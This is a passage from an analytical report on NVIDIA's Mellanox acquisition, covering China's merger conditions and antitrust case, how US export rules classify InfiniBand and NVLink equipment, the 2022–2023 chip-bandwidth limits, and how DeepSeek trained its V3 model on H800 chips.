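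- **Open software:** NVIDIA must keep Mellanox's commitment to open-source communication software, including the software for collective operations.
- **Confidentiality:** NVIDIA must protect information it receives from rival makers of accelerators and network equipment, and keep its GPU and networking teams completely separate.

Akin Gump had never seen SAMR require a right to stockpile before. In May 2020, the firm interpreted this condition and the open-source condition as protection against tighter US export restrictions. The United States restricted advanced AI chips more than two years later, so SAMR had apparently prepared well in advance. A year's stock would not help a buyer for long, but open-source software can remain useful after the hardware supply stops.

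The ban on tying addresses the bundling problem directly. The discount in the $100 million example would probably breach it, since customers who bought only GPUs would pay more for them. But the condition protects only customers in China.

For six years, until April 2026, NVIDIA could not ask SAMR to remove the conditions. They remain binding until SAMR formally lifts them (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*).

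### The undisclosed conditions

SAMR redacted the other two conditions as confidential, which Akin Gump called a first for the regulator. The firm guessed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputer customers probably had military links. It also mentioned a rumour that SAMR had wanted the companies to keep their research and development separate.

On 2 December 2026, Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, answered questions from two committees of the US House of Representatives. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of them, accused NVIDIA that day of a "secret agreement" not to bring critical technology to the United States (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who had resigned and returned the previous month, faced the same charge in the Senate a day later. He replied, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement"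 (Shalev, *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*, 2026). Huang added that NVIDIA had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel anyway, and that its staff there had grown from 2,500 to about 7,000.

NVIDIA agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States after SAMR threatened to block the deal. Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's general counsel, Teter, as saying that the Chinese side did not want NVIDIA to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and thereby cut off customers in China. Teter testified under oath, and the committees published the transcript on 7 December, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

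The Associated Press says this promise was redacted in documents, so it is probably one of the two hidden conditions, although Reuters could not confirm the link a few days earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *'Secret' Nvidia-China deal for Mellanox reportedly included thousands of GPUs* also relays a report that the undisclosed terms let Chinese companies buy thousands of NVIDIA's GPUs. That claim is much less well supported than Teter's sworn account.

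The arrangement was less unusual than Moolenaar's description suggests. SAMR's public 2020 decision disclosed that two conditions were confidential, and companies often accept a regulator's terms to complete a merger. The content is still important because it confirms that China wanted to keep InfiniBand beyond the reach of US export law. A promise about where NVIDIA would keep its technology could only partly achieve that, because US rules also cover some foreign-made products, wherever the engineers work, and NVIDIA couldn't control what the US government would restrict.

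### The antitrust case

On 9 December 2024, SAMR announced that it was investigating NVIDIA for suspected breaches of China's anti-monopoly law and of the Mellanox conditions. NVIDIA said it was committed to fair competition (Caixin Global, 2024). Many observers attributed the timing more to trade than to networks. *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (Lim, 2024) linked the case to Donald Trump's approaching return as US president.

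Nine months later, on 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken both the law and the 2020 decision. It also said it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). The timing again invited suspicion, though it does not settle whether the finding is right.

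SAMR had not published its final conclusions by early December 2026, two years after it opened the case, and the conditions remained in force.

A fine would probably not hurt NVIDIA much. Globes' *China alleges Nvidia violated antitrust laws in buying Mellanox* gives a range of 1% to 10% of NVIDIA's revenue in China, which was $17 billion in the last full financial year before the finding. The maximum would then be $1.7 billion, less than three days' profit at the rate of NVIDIA's latest quarter. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page gives a ceiling of $28 billion for severe violations. That exceeds NVIDIA's revenue in China for the year, so it must be based on worldwide sales or some multiple of the normal fine. Whatever the fine, an open case gives Beijing a reason to restrict NVIDIA's business in China whenever it chooses, and that harm is harder to measure.

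### When supplying China would break US law

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a thousand servers, each with eight of NVIDIA's best GPUs and eight InfiniBand adapters. SAMR's conditions require NVIDIA to supply the company on terms no worse than other customers get, but US rules require a licence for the GPUs. If BIS refuses the licence, NVIDIA cannot ship the servers under US law, and SAMR may find that NVIDIA has broken the conditions by not shipping them.

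The export ban affects the adapters even if US law would allow NVIDIA to export them separately. heise online's *China* points out that the ban covers complete NVIDIA servers, which contain Mellanox network technology, and that the company's GPU and networking divisions are now closely integrated. That integration may also cause NVIDIA difficulty because one of SAMR's conditions was to keep the GPU and networking teams apart.

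NVIDIA has tried to stay within US limits by selling less powerful chips in China. This maintains some supply, but Chinese customers get a worse product than customers elsewhere, which SAMR could call discrimination. NVIDIA says in its filings that SAMR's findings concern its compliance with US export controls. By that account, if NVIDIA broke its promise to China, it did so only because US law left it no choice.

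The argument is persuasive for advanced GPUs. No company can reasonably promise to supply goods that its own government forbids it to export, and SAMR's stockpiling condition suggests that the regulator knew this might happen. But SAMR still decides whether a foreign law excuses a breach of a Chinese decision, and a regulator that wants leverage over Washington has little reason to accept that excuse.

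NVIDIA's reply would be much weaker if the case also concerned network equipment sold on its own. If a Chinese company orders only InfiniBand switches and US law allows the sale, the duty to supply applies in full. NVIDIA could not blame export controls for refusing the order, charging an unfair price or requiring the customer to buy GPUs as well. The duty gives Chinese buyers a legal claim to InfiniBand equipment that they would not otherwise have, but only to items that NVIDIA can export without a licence or with one that BIS is willing to grant.

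## How US export law classifies InfiniBand equipment

Whether NVIDIA can sell InfiniBand switches to a Chinese company without a licence depends first on how the Commerce Control List classifies them. InfiniBand does not appear by name in the list's entries for computers or telecommunications equipment. The closest match is ECCN 4A003.g, which covers equipment that links computers at high speed. An InfiniBand switch may well belong there and need a licence for China, but an adapter or a simple copper cable probably doesn't. A GPU server needs a licence because of its GPUs, whatever network it uses.

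### The entry for links between computers

Entry 4A003.g, as published on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, covers equipment "specially designed" for "aggregating the performance" of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 GB/s per link in one direction. A GPU server clearly meets BIS's definition of a digital computer, which is equipment that accepts data, stores data or instructions, processes data with a changeable set of instructions and outputs the result.

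A note exempts internal connections (such as a computer's backplane), passive equipment, and devices called "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". These exemptions are important for classifying adapters and cables.

The United States controls 4A003.g items for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The national security control applies to countries with an X in NS Column 2 of the country chart. China has an X in that column, so a shipment there needs a licence unless an exception applies.

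The most useful licence exception, GBS, has no limit on value, but BIS's *§ 740.4 Shipments to Country Group B countries (GBS)* restricts it to countries in Group B and to items that need a licence only for national security reasons. China is in Group D:1, not Group B. The national security controls are meant to keep these items from adding to the military potential of D:1 countries, according to PocketLaw's *Section 742.4 National Security*, a copy of the rule. Another exception covers 4A003.g orders of up to $5,000, but BIS's *Part 740* limits that to Group B too. Exceptions for temporary exports and replacement parts would not let anyone equip a new Chinese cluster.

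Suppose NVIDIA ships switches classified under 4A003.g. Germany has no X in NS Column 2, so a shipment there needs no licence. Malaysia has an X, but licence exception GBS covers the shipment. China has an X and no suitable exception, so a shipment there needs a licence. Because GBS depends on the destination, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could also receive the switches under GBS, unless a rule about the buyer or the intended use prevented it.

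Slower or more ordinary equipment can fall under a lower tier, 4A994.j. It covers external connections between computers at more than 80 megabytes per second (MB/s), or 0.64 Gb/s, which even basic office Ethernet exceeds. The equipment doesn't have to aggregate the computers' performance, and the same exemptions apply. This tier is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and China has no X in the anti-terrorism column, so the classification of a switch not covered by 4A003.g doesn't by itself create a licence requirement for China.

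### A threshold that modern networks all exceed

The 2.0 GB/s threshold comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law, and British law has the same entry and threshold. BIS (2023) amended 4A003 and other entries to carry out decisions members made in December 2021, but the threshold for links is still 2.0 GB/s. Members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so the United States can't easily change the shared list. But it can add its own controls, as it did for AI chips in October 2022.

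In the units that network engineers use, 2.0 GB/s is 16 Gb/s. Four-lane InfiniBand ports compare with it as follows:

| Generation | Nominal speed | Usable data in one direction | Multiple of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDR (2001) | 10 Gb/s | 1.0 GB/s | 0.5 |
| DDR (2005) | 20 Gb/s | 2.0 GB/s | 1 |
| QDR (2007) | 40 Gb/s | 4.0 GB/s | 2 |
| NDR (2022) | 400 Gb/s | about 50 GB/s | 25 |
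| XDR (2024) | 800 Gb/s | about 100 GB/s | 50 |

A DDR port carries exactly 2.0 GB/s of usable data. Entry 4A003.g applies to rates "exceeding" 2.0 GB/s, so it does not cover the port if only usable data counts. If encoding bits also count, the port runs at 2.5 GB/s and is over the limit. BIS's definition of "data signaling rate", a term in the telecommunications entries, includes coding bits, but 4A003.g refers only to "data rates", so it is unclear whether they count here.

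That ambiguity affects only very old equipment. Every InfiniBand generation since 2007 exceeds the threshold, as does the 25 Gb/s Ethernet (3.1 GB/s) in many ordinary data centres. If an 800 Gb/s port is split into eight links, each still carries 12.5 GB/s, six times the threshold. To stay below it, a builder would have to replace each 400 Gb/s connection with forty 10 Gb/s links.

When the threshold was set near the top of the market, speed alone identified supercomputer equipment. It now separates almost nothing that a cluster builder would buy, so classification depends on the rest of the entry. These are the most likely results for six products:

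| Product | Likely entry | Licence for China because of its classification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand switch | 4A003.g, or 5A991 on a narrow reading | Yes under 4A003.g, no under 5A991 |
| InfiniBand adapter without encryption | 5A991 | No |
| Passive copper cable | EAR99 | No |
| Ethernet switch of the same speed | 5A991, though possibly 4A003.g if built for AI clusters | Usually no |
| NVLink switch sold on its own | 4A003.g or 4A003.c, unless its links count as internal | Probably |
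| GPU server with adapters inside | 4A090 or 4A003.z | Yes |

### Is an InfiniBand switch "specially designed"?

An InfiniBand switch is external, active and far above the threshold. It is also hard to fit into the exemptions, because it is a separate box rather than a controller that gives one computer access to a network. The remaining question is whether its makers specially designed it to aggregate computers' performance.

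The regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers a product if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. The second releases some parts, components and accessories, for example those with the same form and function as a part of an uncontrolled product in production. These releases don't cover complete equipment. BIS calls an assembled product that is ready for its intended use an "end item", which seems to describe a switch. But BIS calls something a "component" if it is useful only together with an end item, and a switch is useless without computers, so an exporter could at least argue that the releases apply.

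The makers' descriptions of their equipment support controlling it. Mellanox Technologies wrote in its annual report for 2014 (*Form 10-K*) that it had "specifically designed" its switch chips to move "cluster interconnect data" between ports with high bandwidth and low latency. NVIDIA markets its 400 Gb/s Quantum-2 switches for "extreme-scale systems" and advertises their in-network computing. The best evidence is SHARP, which adds up gradients inside the switch, because its purpose is to help many processors finish one calculation sooner, and ordinary networks don't need it.

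There are reasonable arguments on the other side. Mellanox also sold InfiniBand for storage, financial services and company data centres, and InfiniBand's founders meant it to replace general-purpose connections. Its SwitchX chips, introduced in 2011, worked with both InfiniBand and Ethernet and could detect which one a port was connected to. It would be odd if the same chip were specially designed for clusters when someone plugged in one kind of cable but not the other. (The definition doesn't require a product to have only one use, though, so this weakens the case for control without defeating it.)

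An exporter might also make a more technical objection, that an InfiniBand network doesn't aggregate the performance of its servers because the list doesn't combine their performance. Entry 4A003.b covers computers whose "adjusted peak performance" (APP), a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, is above 70 weighted teraflops. To calculate APP, exporters must add together the performance of processors that share memory, but not of processors connected by a local area network or by communication that software carries out. Processors count as sharing memory only if hardware can fetch data from anywhere in the system "without the involvement of any software mechanism". RDMA probably doesn't meet this test, because software has to request each transfer. Each server on an InfiniBand network would then count as a separate computer.

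This objection seems to read 4A003.g too narrowly. 4A003.c already covers electronic assemblies that combine processors so that their total APP exceeds the limit. If 4A003.g applied only to connections that combine performance in that sense, it would add very little. Its reference to "external interconnections" between computers makes more sense if it also covers networks that let separate machines work on one problem.

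The wording of 4A003.g probably covers a modern InfiniBand switch, especially one with SHARP. This is open to dispute because the wording does not specify how closely computers must work together before a network aggregates their performance.

A switch that doesn't meet 4A003.g falls under the telecommunications entries. The stricter entry, 5A001, covers items such as underwater communications, phone interception and jamming equipment, and has no speed threshold that would cover a data-centre switch. The less strict entry, 5A991, covers almost any modern switch. It includes equipment that switches packets and equipment with "dynamic adaptive routing", which BIS defines as automatic rerouting based on current network conditions. InfiniBand's adaptive routing fits that definition well. Like 4A994, 5A991 applies only for anti-terrorism reasons, so it doesn't require a licence for China.

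An exporter can't choose the milder entry. The telecommunications check applies in addition to the computer entries, which suggests that a match with 5A991 doesn't cancel a match with 4A003.g.

### Adapters, encryption and cables

An adapter is much more likely than a switch to fall outside 4A003.g. BIS defines a communications channel controller as the physical interface that controls the flow of digital information, and as an assembly that can go into a computer "to provide communications access". This definition closely matches an InfiniBand adapter. RDMA adapters do more than older network cards, but they are still the interface between a computer and its network.

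The exemption for network access controllers fits InfiniBand adapters less well. Elsewhere the list refers to such a controller's "related common medium", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of older Ethernet, where many computers shared one cable. Each InfiniBand cable connects only two devices. This probably doesn't matter, because an adapter needs only one exemption.

The exemption also applies to 4A994.j, so the adapter fits best under 5A991. That entry covers communication channel controllers with an output above 64,000 bits per second, and a 400 Gb/s adapter is more than six million times faster. That classification alone does not require a licence for China. The list therefore appears to place no national security control on the adapter, though it may place one on the switch. A large cluster needs switches, so a buyer who could get only the adapters would be limited. However,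 NVIDIA sells ConnectX-7 cards that work with Ethernet as well as InfiniBand, so that buyer could connect them to Ethernet switches instead.

Encryption can change an adapter's classification, because some adapters encrypt data as they send it and the list has separate entries for such products. Broadly, 5A002 covers strong encryption and carries a national security control, while 5A992 covers mass-market encryption products and carries only the anti-terrorism control. Even for products under 5A002, an exception called ENC permits many exports, including sales to commercial buyers in China. NVIDIA also makes adapters without this encryption. Its *Firmware Compatible Products* includes 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 InfiniBand adapters marked "No Crypto". Network traffic encryption would not be a reason to classify those adapters under the encryption entries.

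The classification of a cable depends on whether it contains electronics. A passive copper cable is exempt from 4A003.g and 4A994.j as passive equipment, and no telecommunications entry seems to describe it, so it is probably EAR99. Active cables and optical transceivers do not qualify for this exemption. But they are more likely to be components than complete equipment, so one that also works in ordinary Ethernet switches could probably qualify for the releases in the definition of "specially designed". It might then fall under 5A991, which covers equipment with lasers at wavelengths above 1,000 nanometres. Longer-range data-centre optics typically use 1,310 nanometres, while many short-range ones use 850.

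Entry 5A991 covers plain optical fibre that is more than 50 metres long and single-mode, the type used over longer distances. The stricter entry 5A001 covers only fibre that is longer than 500 metres and can withstand a tension of 2 billion newtons per square metre in testing. That is about three times the tension usually used to test telecommunications fibre, so the cables in a training cluster should fall well below it.

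### Ethernet and NVLink switches

An Ethernet switch with 400 Gb/s ports exceeds the 2.0 GB/s threshold by a factor of 25, as does its InfiniBand equivalent. 4A003.g normally doesn't cover the Ethernet switch because its designers meant it to carry any kind of traffic, such as web pages, video and backups. If BIS applied the entry to every fast switch that could be used in a cluster, the words "specially designed" would have very little effect, and much of the equipment in Chinese data centres would need a licence.

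Ethernet equipment for AI training is harder to classify. The entry's text doesn't make the choice of protocol decisive, and the congestion control and routing in NVIDIA's Spectrum-X serve much the same purpose as InfiniBand's. If a Quantum-2 switch is specially designed to aggregate computers' performance, it is hard to explain why a Spectrum-X switch isn't. SHARP is a stronger reason to classify InfiniBand equipment under the entry, but version 1.1 of the Ultra Ethernet standard adds similar operations to Ethernet.

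Reading the rules strictly for InfiniBand but leniently for AI Ethernet would also make little sense as policy. Meta trained on both and got equivalent performance, so a Chinese buyer who was refused InfiniBand could order Ethernet instead.

NVLink switches fit the purpose of 4A003.g better than either. They are designed to make many GPUs behave like one, and GPUs can use NVLink to read one another's memory through hardware. An H100 has 450 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, split among 18 links, so each link carries 25 GB/s each way, more than 12 times the threshold.

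NVLink is difficult to classify because its connections aren't always clearly internal or external. In an eight-GPU server, the NVLink switch chips are inside the case, so they count as internal. A 72-GPU rack is less clear because NVLink switches in separate trays connect many compute trays, each with its own main processors and operating system. Those connections would be internal if the rack counts as one computer, but external if each tray does. Even if they are internal, 4A003.c might apply to an NVLink switch, because it covers assemblies that aggregate processors. That entry has a stricter national security control and isn't eligible for GBS.

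In practice this affects few sales, because an NVLink switch is of little use without NVIDIA's GPUs, and exporting the best of those to China already requires a licence.

### Servers, AI chips and SHARP

A later rule (Federal Register, 2023) describes the October 2022 controls on AI hardware as covering certain advanced chips, computer goods that contain those chips, and supercomputers. The entry for these computer goods is 4A090. Its heading mentions "related equipment", but every item listed under it is a computer, electronic assembly or component that contains a chip above the AI-chip limits.

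A server with eight H100s meets that description, so it needs a licence for China. It may also be powerful enough for the older computer entry. Each H100 can perform up to 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second without its specialised matrix units. The APP formula multiplies this by 0.3 for most processors, so eight GPUs that share memory reach:

8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82 weighted teraflops

That is above the limit of 70 in 4A003.b. A computer that meets both tests falls under 4A003.z. Some newer AI GPUs have far lower 64-bit performance and might not reach 70, but 4A090 would still cover a server that contains them.

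Adapters shipped inside a GPU server don't need their own classification. Under a note to 4A003, related equipment takes the status of the larger system if it is essential to that system but isn't a "principal element" of it. An adapter should qualify because it makes up a small part of the server's value. If the government refuses a licence for the server, the refusal therefore also covers the adapters inside it.

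Paragraph 4A003.z, which also mentions network equipment, applies to a 4A003.g product only if the product also meets the test in 4A090, which requires a chip above the AI-chip limits. The mention of network equipment therefore doesn't by itself bring InfiniBand switches under 4A003.z. The AI-chip limits depend mainly on computing power. An early version also counted the bandwidth between chips, but only for chips that were powerful enough. An exporter seeking a licence for a 4A003.z item must report the item's total processing performance (TPP), according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations.

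A switch with SHARP does perform calculations, so its TPP can be compared with the control limits. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000. Under the limits that BIS adopted in October 2023, a chip that scores below 1,600 is never controlled.

NVIDIA does not appear to publish a peak arithmetic rate for SHARP, but the switch's bandwidth limits how much adding it can usefully do. Adding up N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so a switch needs at most one addition for each number that arrives. If its ports receive B terabits per second and each number is b bits long, the switch performs at most B/b trillion additions per second. Its score is then at most:

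(B / b) × b = B

The length of the numbers cancels out, leaving the total bandwidth in terabits per second. A Quantum-2 switch with 64 ports at 400 Gb/s scores 25.6. A 144-port switch at 800 Gb/s would score about 115 even if one chip did all the work. The rules count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Counting each SHARP addition as two would double the larger score to 230, about a seventh of 1,600.

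A chip's score depends on its theoretical peak performance, so a switch chip with far more arithmetic hardware than its ports could supply with data might score higher, though NVIDIA has no obvious reason to build one. SHARP therefore strengthens the argument for classifying a switch under 4A003.g, which depends on the switch's purpose, but it provides far too little computing power to trigger 4A003.z.

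Paragraphs 4A003.g and 4A003.z have different effects outside China. Exporters can ship a 4A003.g switch to Group B countries under License Exception GBS, but they cannot use GBS for 4A003.z items. BIS also restricts exceptions for 4A003.z items when the buyer is headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. Classifying InfiniBand switches under 4A003.g would therefore not be enough to keep them out of Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

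### What the makers say

The ECCNs that manufacturers assign to their products are the best practical guide to how the industry interprets the list. NVIDIA provides its classifications through an online search by part number. This report has not confirmed which ECCNs NVIDIA, Dell, Lenovo and HPE assign to their current InfiniBand switches and adapters. The likely entries in the table of six products are interpretations of the regulations, not official classifications.

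A manufacturer's classification code would not be conclusive either. NVIDIA says its classifications are for information only and that users are responsible for complying with the law. NVIDIA's search results can also include a formal BIS ruling on a product, if one exists. Such a ruling on a Quantum-2 switch would be much stronger evidence, because it would show whether BIS thinks the switch aggregates computers' performance.

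Mellanox's annual reports give only indirect evidence of how its products were classified. In its report for 2018, reproduced on the company-filings website Docoh, Mellanox told investors that export rules applied to "the encryption or other features contained in some of our products". It warned that it might be unable to ship those products to certain customers if it failed "to continue to receive licenses". The passage does not give an ECCN. It suggests that encryption was the company's main concern and that at least some of its products needed licences, but "other features" is vague and could include high-speed links.

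Mellanox's dominant position in China shows that a great deal of its equipment was reaching the country, but not whether the switches needed a licence. The authorities could have required licences and routinely approved the sales.

### Equipment designed in Israel

These classifications matter only if the equipment is subject to the EAR, and much InfiniBand technology comes from outside the United States. In 2014, Mellanox had its engineering headquarters in Yokneam, Israel, and 1,188 of its 1,549 full-time employees worked in Israel. TSMC made Mellanox's chips in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers assembled Mellanox's switches and adapters.

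The EAR applies to a switch because of facts about the switch itself, so NVIDIA's ownership alone does not make a foreign-made one subject to it. A foreign-made switch can become subject to the EAR in several ways, most simply by passing through the United States. If NVIDIA ships an Israeli-designed switch from a warehouse in California to Shanghai, the EAR applies wherever the switch was made.

A switch made abroad that never enters the United States can still be subject to the EAR if it contains enough US parts. For China, the usual limit is 25% of the product's value, counting only US parts that would themselves need a licence to go there. Suppose a factory in Mexico builds a $30,000 switch. If it contains $6,000 of such parts, or 20%, this rule does not apply. If it contains $9,000, or 30%, the whole switch is subject to the EAR.

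The foreign direct product rule can apply to a switch that contains no American parts. One version covers goods going to China that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, if both the technology or software and the goods are subject to national security controls. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate product of the technology or software, so the rule might cover a switch chip designed with US software but not the finished switch.

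If the switch is classified under 4A003.g, it carries a national security control and this version of the rule can apply to it. This version can't apply to a switch classified under 5A991, although broader versions apply to some listed buyers and to supercomputers.

NVIDIA's promise to China's regulator to keep key Mellanox technology out of the United States reduces the risk that more foreign-made switches will become direct products of American technology. That could happen if the design work moved from Israel to California, because more of the technology would then be American. Even if the work stays in Israel, the chips may depend on American design software and manufacturing tools.

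Israel also has its own export controls. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it uses the arrangement's list of civilian goods with military uses. If a switch matches the wording of 4A003.g, an exporter shipping it from Israel to China may need an Israeli licence even when no American one is required.

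## The US limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, 2022 to 2023

From October 2022 to November 2023, US export rules covered AI chips partly according to how fast they could exchange data with other chips. This is the clearest test so far of controlling AI through interconnect speed, and it achieved little. NVIDIA slowed the NVLink connections on the chips it sold to China but left nearly all their AI computing power intact. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those chips to train a model that, by its own evaluation, was comparable to GPT-4o. The limit applied to data going into and out of the chip itself and did not restrict InfiniBand, which connected DeepSeek's nodes.

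### The October 2022 test

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List. From 21 October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing score, an early version of total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting all its connections and both directions.

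A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

The bandwidth figure excluded connections to volatile memory, such as the fast memory beside a GPU. Counting them would have put almost any large AI chip over the limit. The figure included any speed that a chip was "programmable to have", so NVIDIA could not comply by lowering the speed with a software setting that customers could reverse.

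BIS wanted to stop China from using AI and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. A bandwidth condition fits that aim because a powerful chip with slow connections to other chips is less useful for training large models. Such a chip is still good for games or graphics, and the limit did not cover it because it applied only to chips with both high performance and high bandwidth.

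BIS's general explanation does not account for the 600 GB/s figure. But both thresholds closely match NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, which scores 4,992 and has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. BIS probably chose them to cover the A100 and anything better.

InfiniBand hardly affected the result. A GPU typically reaches its InfiniBand adapter through PCI Express (PCIe), the ordinary connection between parts of a server. On an H100, PCIe carries about 64 GB/s each way, so it added about 128 GB/s to the chip's total, regardless of the network's speed. The chip in a Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch moves 6,400 GB/s, more than ten times the limit, but even with SHARP it has far too little computing power to meet the other condition.

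An exporter asked BIS how to classify parts for routers and switches that exceeded the new limits. BIS (2023) replied that it had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment and "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4", the computer category. The reply doesn't settle whether 4A003.g covers InfiniBand switches, because the question was about AI-chip limits and the reply mentioned neither 4A003.g nor InfiniBand switches. Taken literally, though, it would rule out 4A003.g for an InfiniBand switch, and so remove the main argument that the switch needs a licence for China.

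BIS did name InfiniBand elsewhere in the same document, where it described a supercomputer as thousands of processor cores in one location, joined by "a high-speed interconnect such as Infiniband or Ethernet". This description makes InfiniBand, like its main competitor Ethernet, a typical feature of a supercomputer, but it does not make InfiniBand a controlled item.

### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA introduced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022 and the H800 the following year. They were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower NVLink.

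| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | NVLink, both directions | Licence for China under the 2022 test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The H800 could exchange about 528 GB/s including PCIe, 12% below the limit. Its processing score was more than three times the other threshold, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions.

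NVIDIA also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training mostly doesn't. The bandwidth test did not require this. The more likely reason is the older limit on computers in 4A003.b, which was then 29 weighted teraflops. A server with eight H100s exceeds that limit, at about 82 weighted teraflops.

The NVLink cut mattered most for tensor parallelism. In the 70-billion-parameter example, tensor-parallel traffic takes 0.6 seconds per step on an H100. On an H800, with 200 GB/s in each direction, it would take 1.4 seconds. Each step also includes 4.1 seconds of calculation, so the total would grow from 4.7 to 5.5 seconds, making training about 17% longer. A company could make up for that by buying about a sixth more GPUs, or by designing a model that relies less on NVLink.

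### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth test

BIS removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. That passage does not name the A800 or H800, but both fit the description.

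The rule's introduction contradicts itself about whether BIS kept the transfer rate parameter. In reply to a comment asking how to calculate the rate, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The new conditions do not include it, and the press release says BIS removed it, so the reply was presumably a drafting error.

The new test uses the processing score and "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The stricter of its two tiers, 3A090.a, covers a data-centre chip that meets either of these conditions:

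- a score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. When BIS introduced this tier, exporters could notify the agency of a planned sale to China and learn within 25 days whether they needed a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

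The density condition addresses a workaround that a limit on processing power alone would allow. If a manufacturer split the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would score 1,664. That is below 4,800, but each chip would still need a licence because its density would be about 6.0. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and would not need a licence, but the buyer would have four times as many chips to connect. According to Export Compliance Daily, a US official described the density condition as a guard against "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers connect larger numbers of weaker chips.

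With bandwidth gone from the test, the H800 needed a licence on its processing score alone, and NVIDIA no longer had to slow NVLink on chips for China. Its next one, the H20, had a score of only about 2,400 but the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The US government then restricted bandwidth again, and this time a chip could need a licence even if it had little computing power. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that on 9 April 2025 the government had informed it that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer.

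### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 256 nodes, with NVLink inside each node and InfiniBand between nodes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists NVLink at 160 GB/s and InfiniBand at 50 GB/s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, NVLink had a theoretical speed of 200 GB/s in each direction, of which 160 GB/s was achievable, and InfiniBand's practical speed was about 40 GB/s. NVLink was therefore three to four times as fast as InfiniBand. On an H100 with the same adapter, NVLink would nominally be nine times as fast as InfiniBand.

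DeepSeek's InfiniBand network ran at a normal speed for the time. Each node had eight 400 Gb/s adapters, one per GPU, and Meta used the same speed for its H100 clusters. DeepSeek's engineers nevertheless describe the adapters as a way to compensate for the slower NVLink.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. Each GPU therefore had to hold more of the model's data. To save memory, the engineers took steps such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them and keeping some training values in lower precision. They divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts across 64 GPUs in eight nodes.

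This arrangement created heavy all-to-all traffic over InfiniBand. Most layers had 256 experts to choose from, 32 on each of eight nodes, and every token used eight experts. If those experts were chosen at random, they would be on 5.3 different nodes on average, and sometimes on all eight nodes. DeepSeek limited each token to four nodes. The software scored each node by the two experts there that best suited the token, picked the four highest-scoring nodes and then chose experts only from those.

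Each token crossed InfiniBand once to each node that held any of its experts, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs within the node. Suppose a GPU sends out 4,096 tokens, each made up of 7,168 8-bit numbers. Sending every token to four nodes means transferring about 117 MB, which takes 2.9 milliseconds at 40 GB/s. Sending them to eight nodes would take twice as long. The experts' results come back as 16-bit numbers, so returning them from four nodes takes another 5.9 milliseconds.

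Even with these savings, communication took about as long as calculation. DeepSeek therefore used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. It pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that a GPU can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other. The engineers report that nearly all the communication between experts overlapped with calculation. However, each GPU had to hold two sets of parameters, for two different parts of the model.

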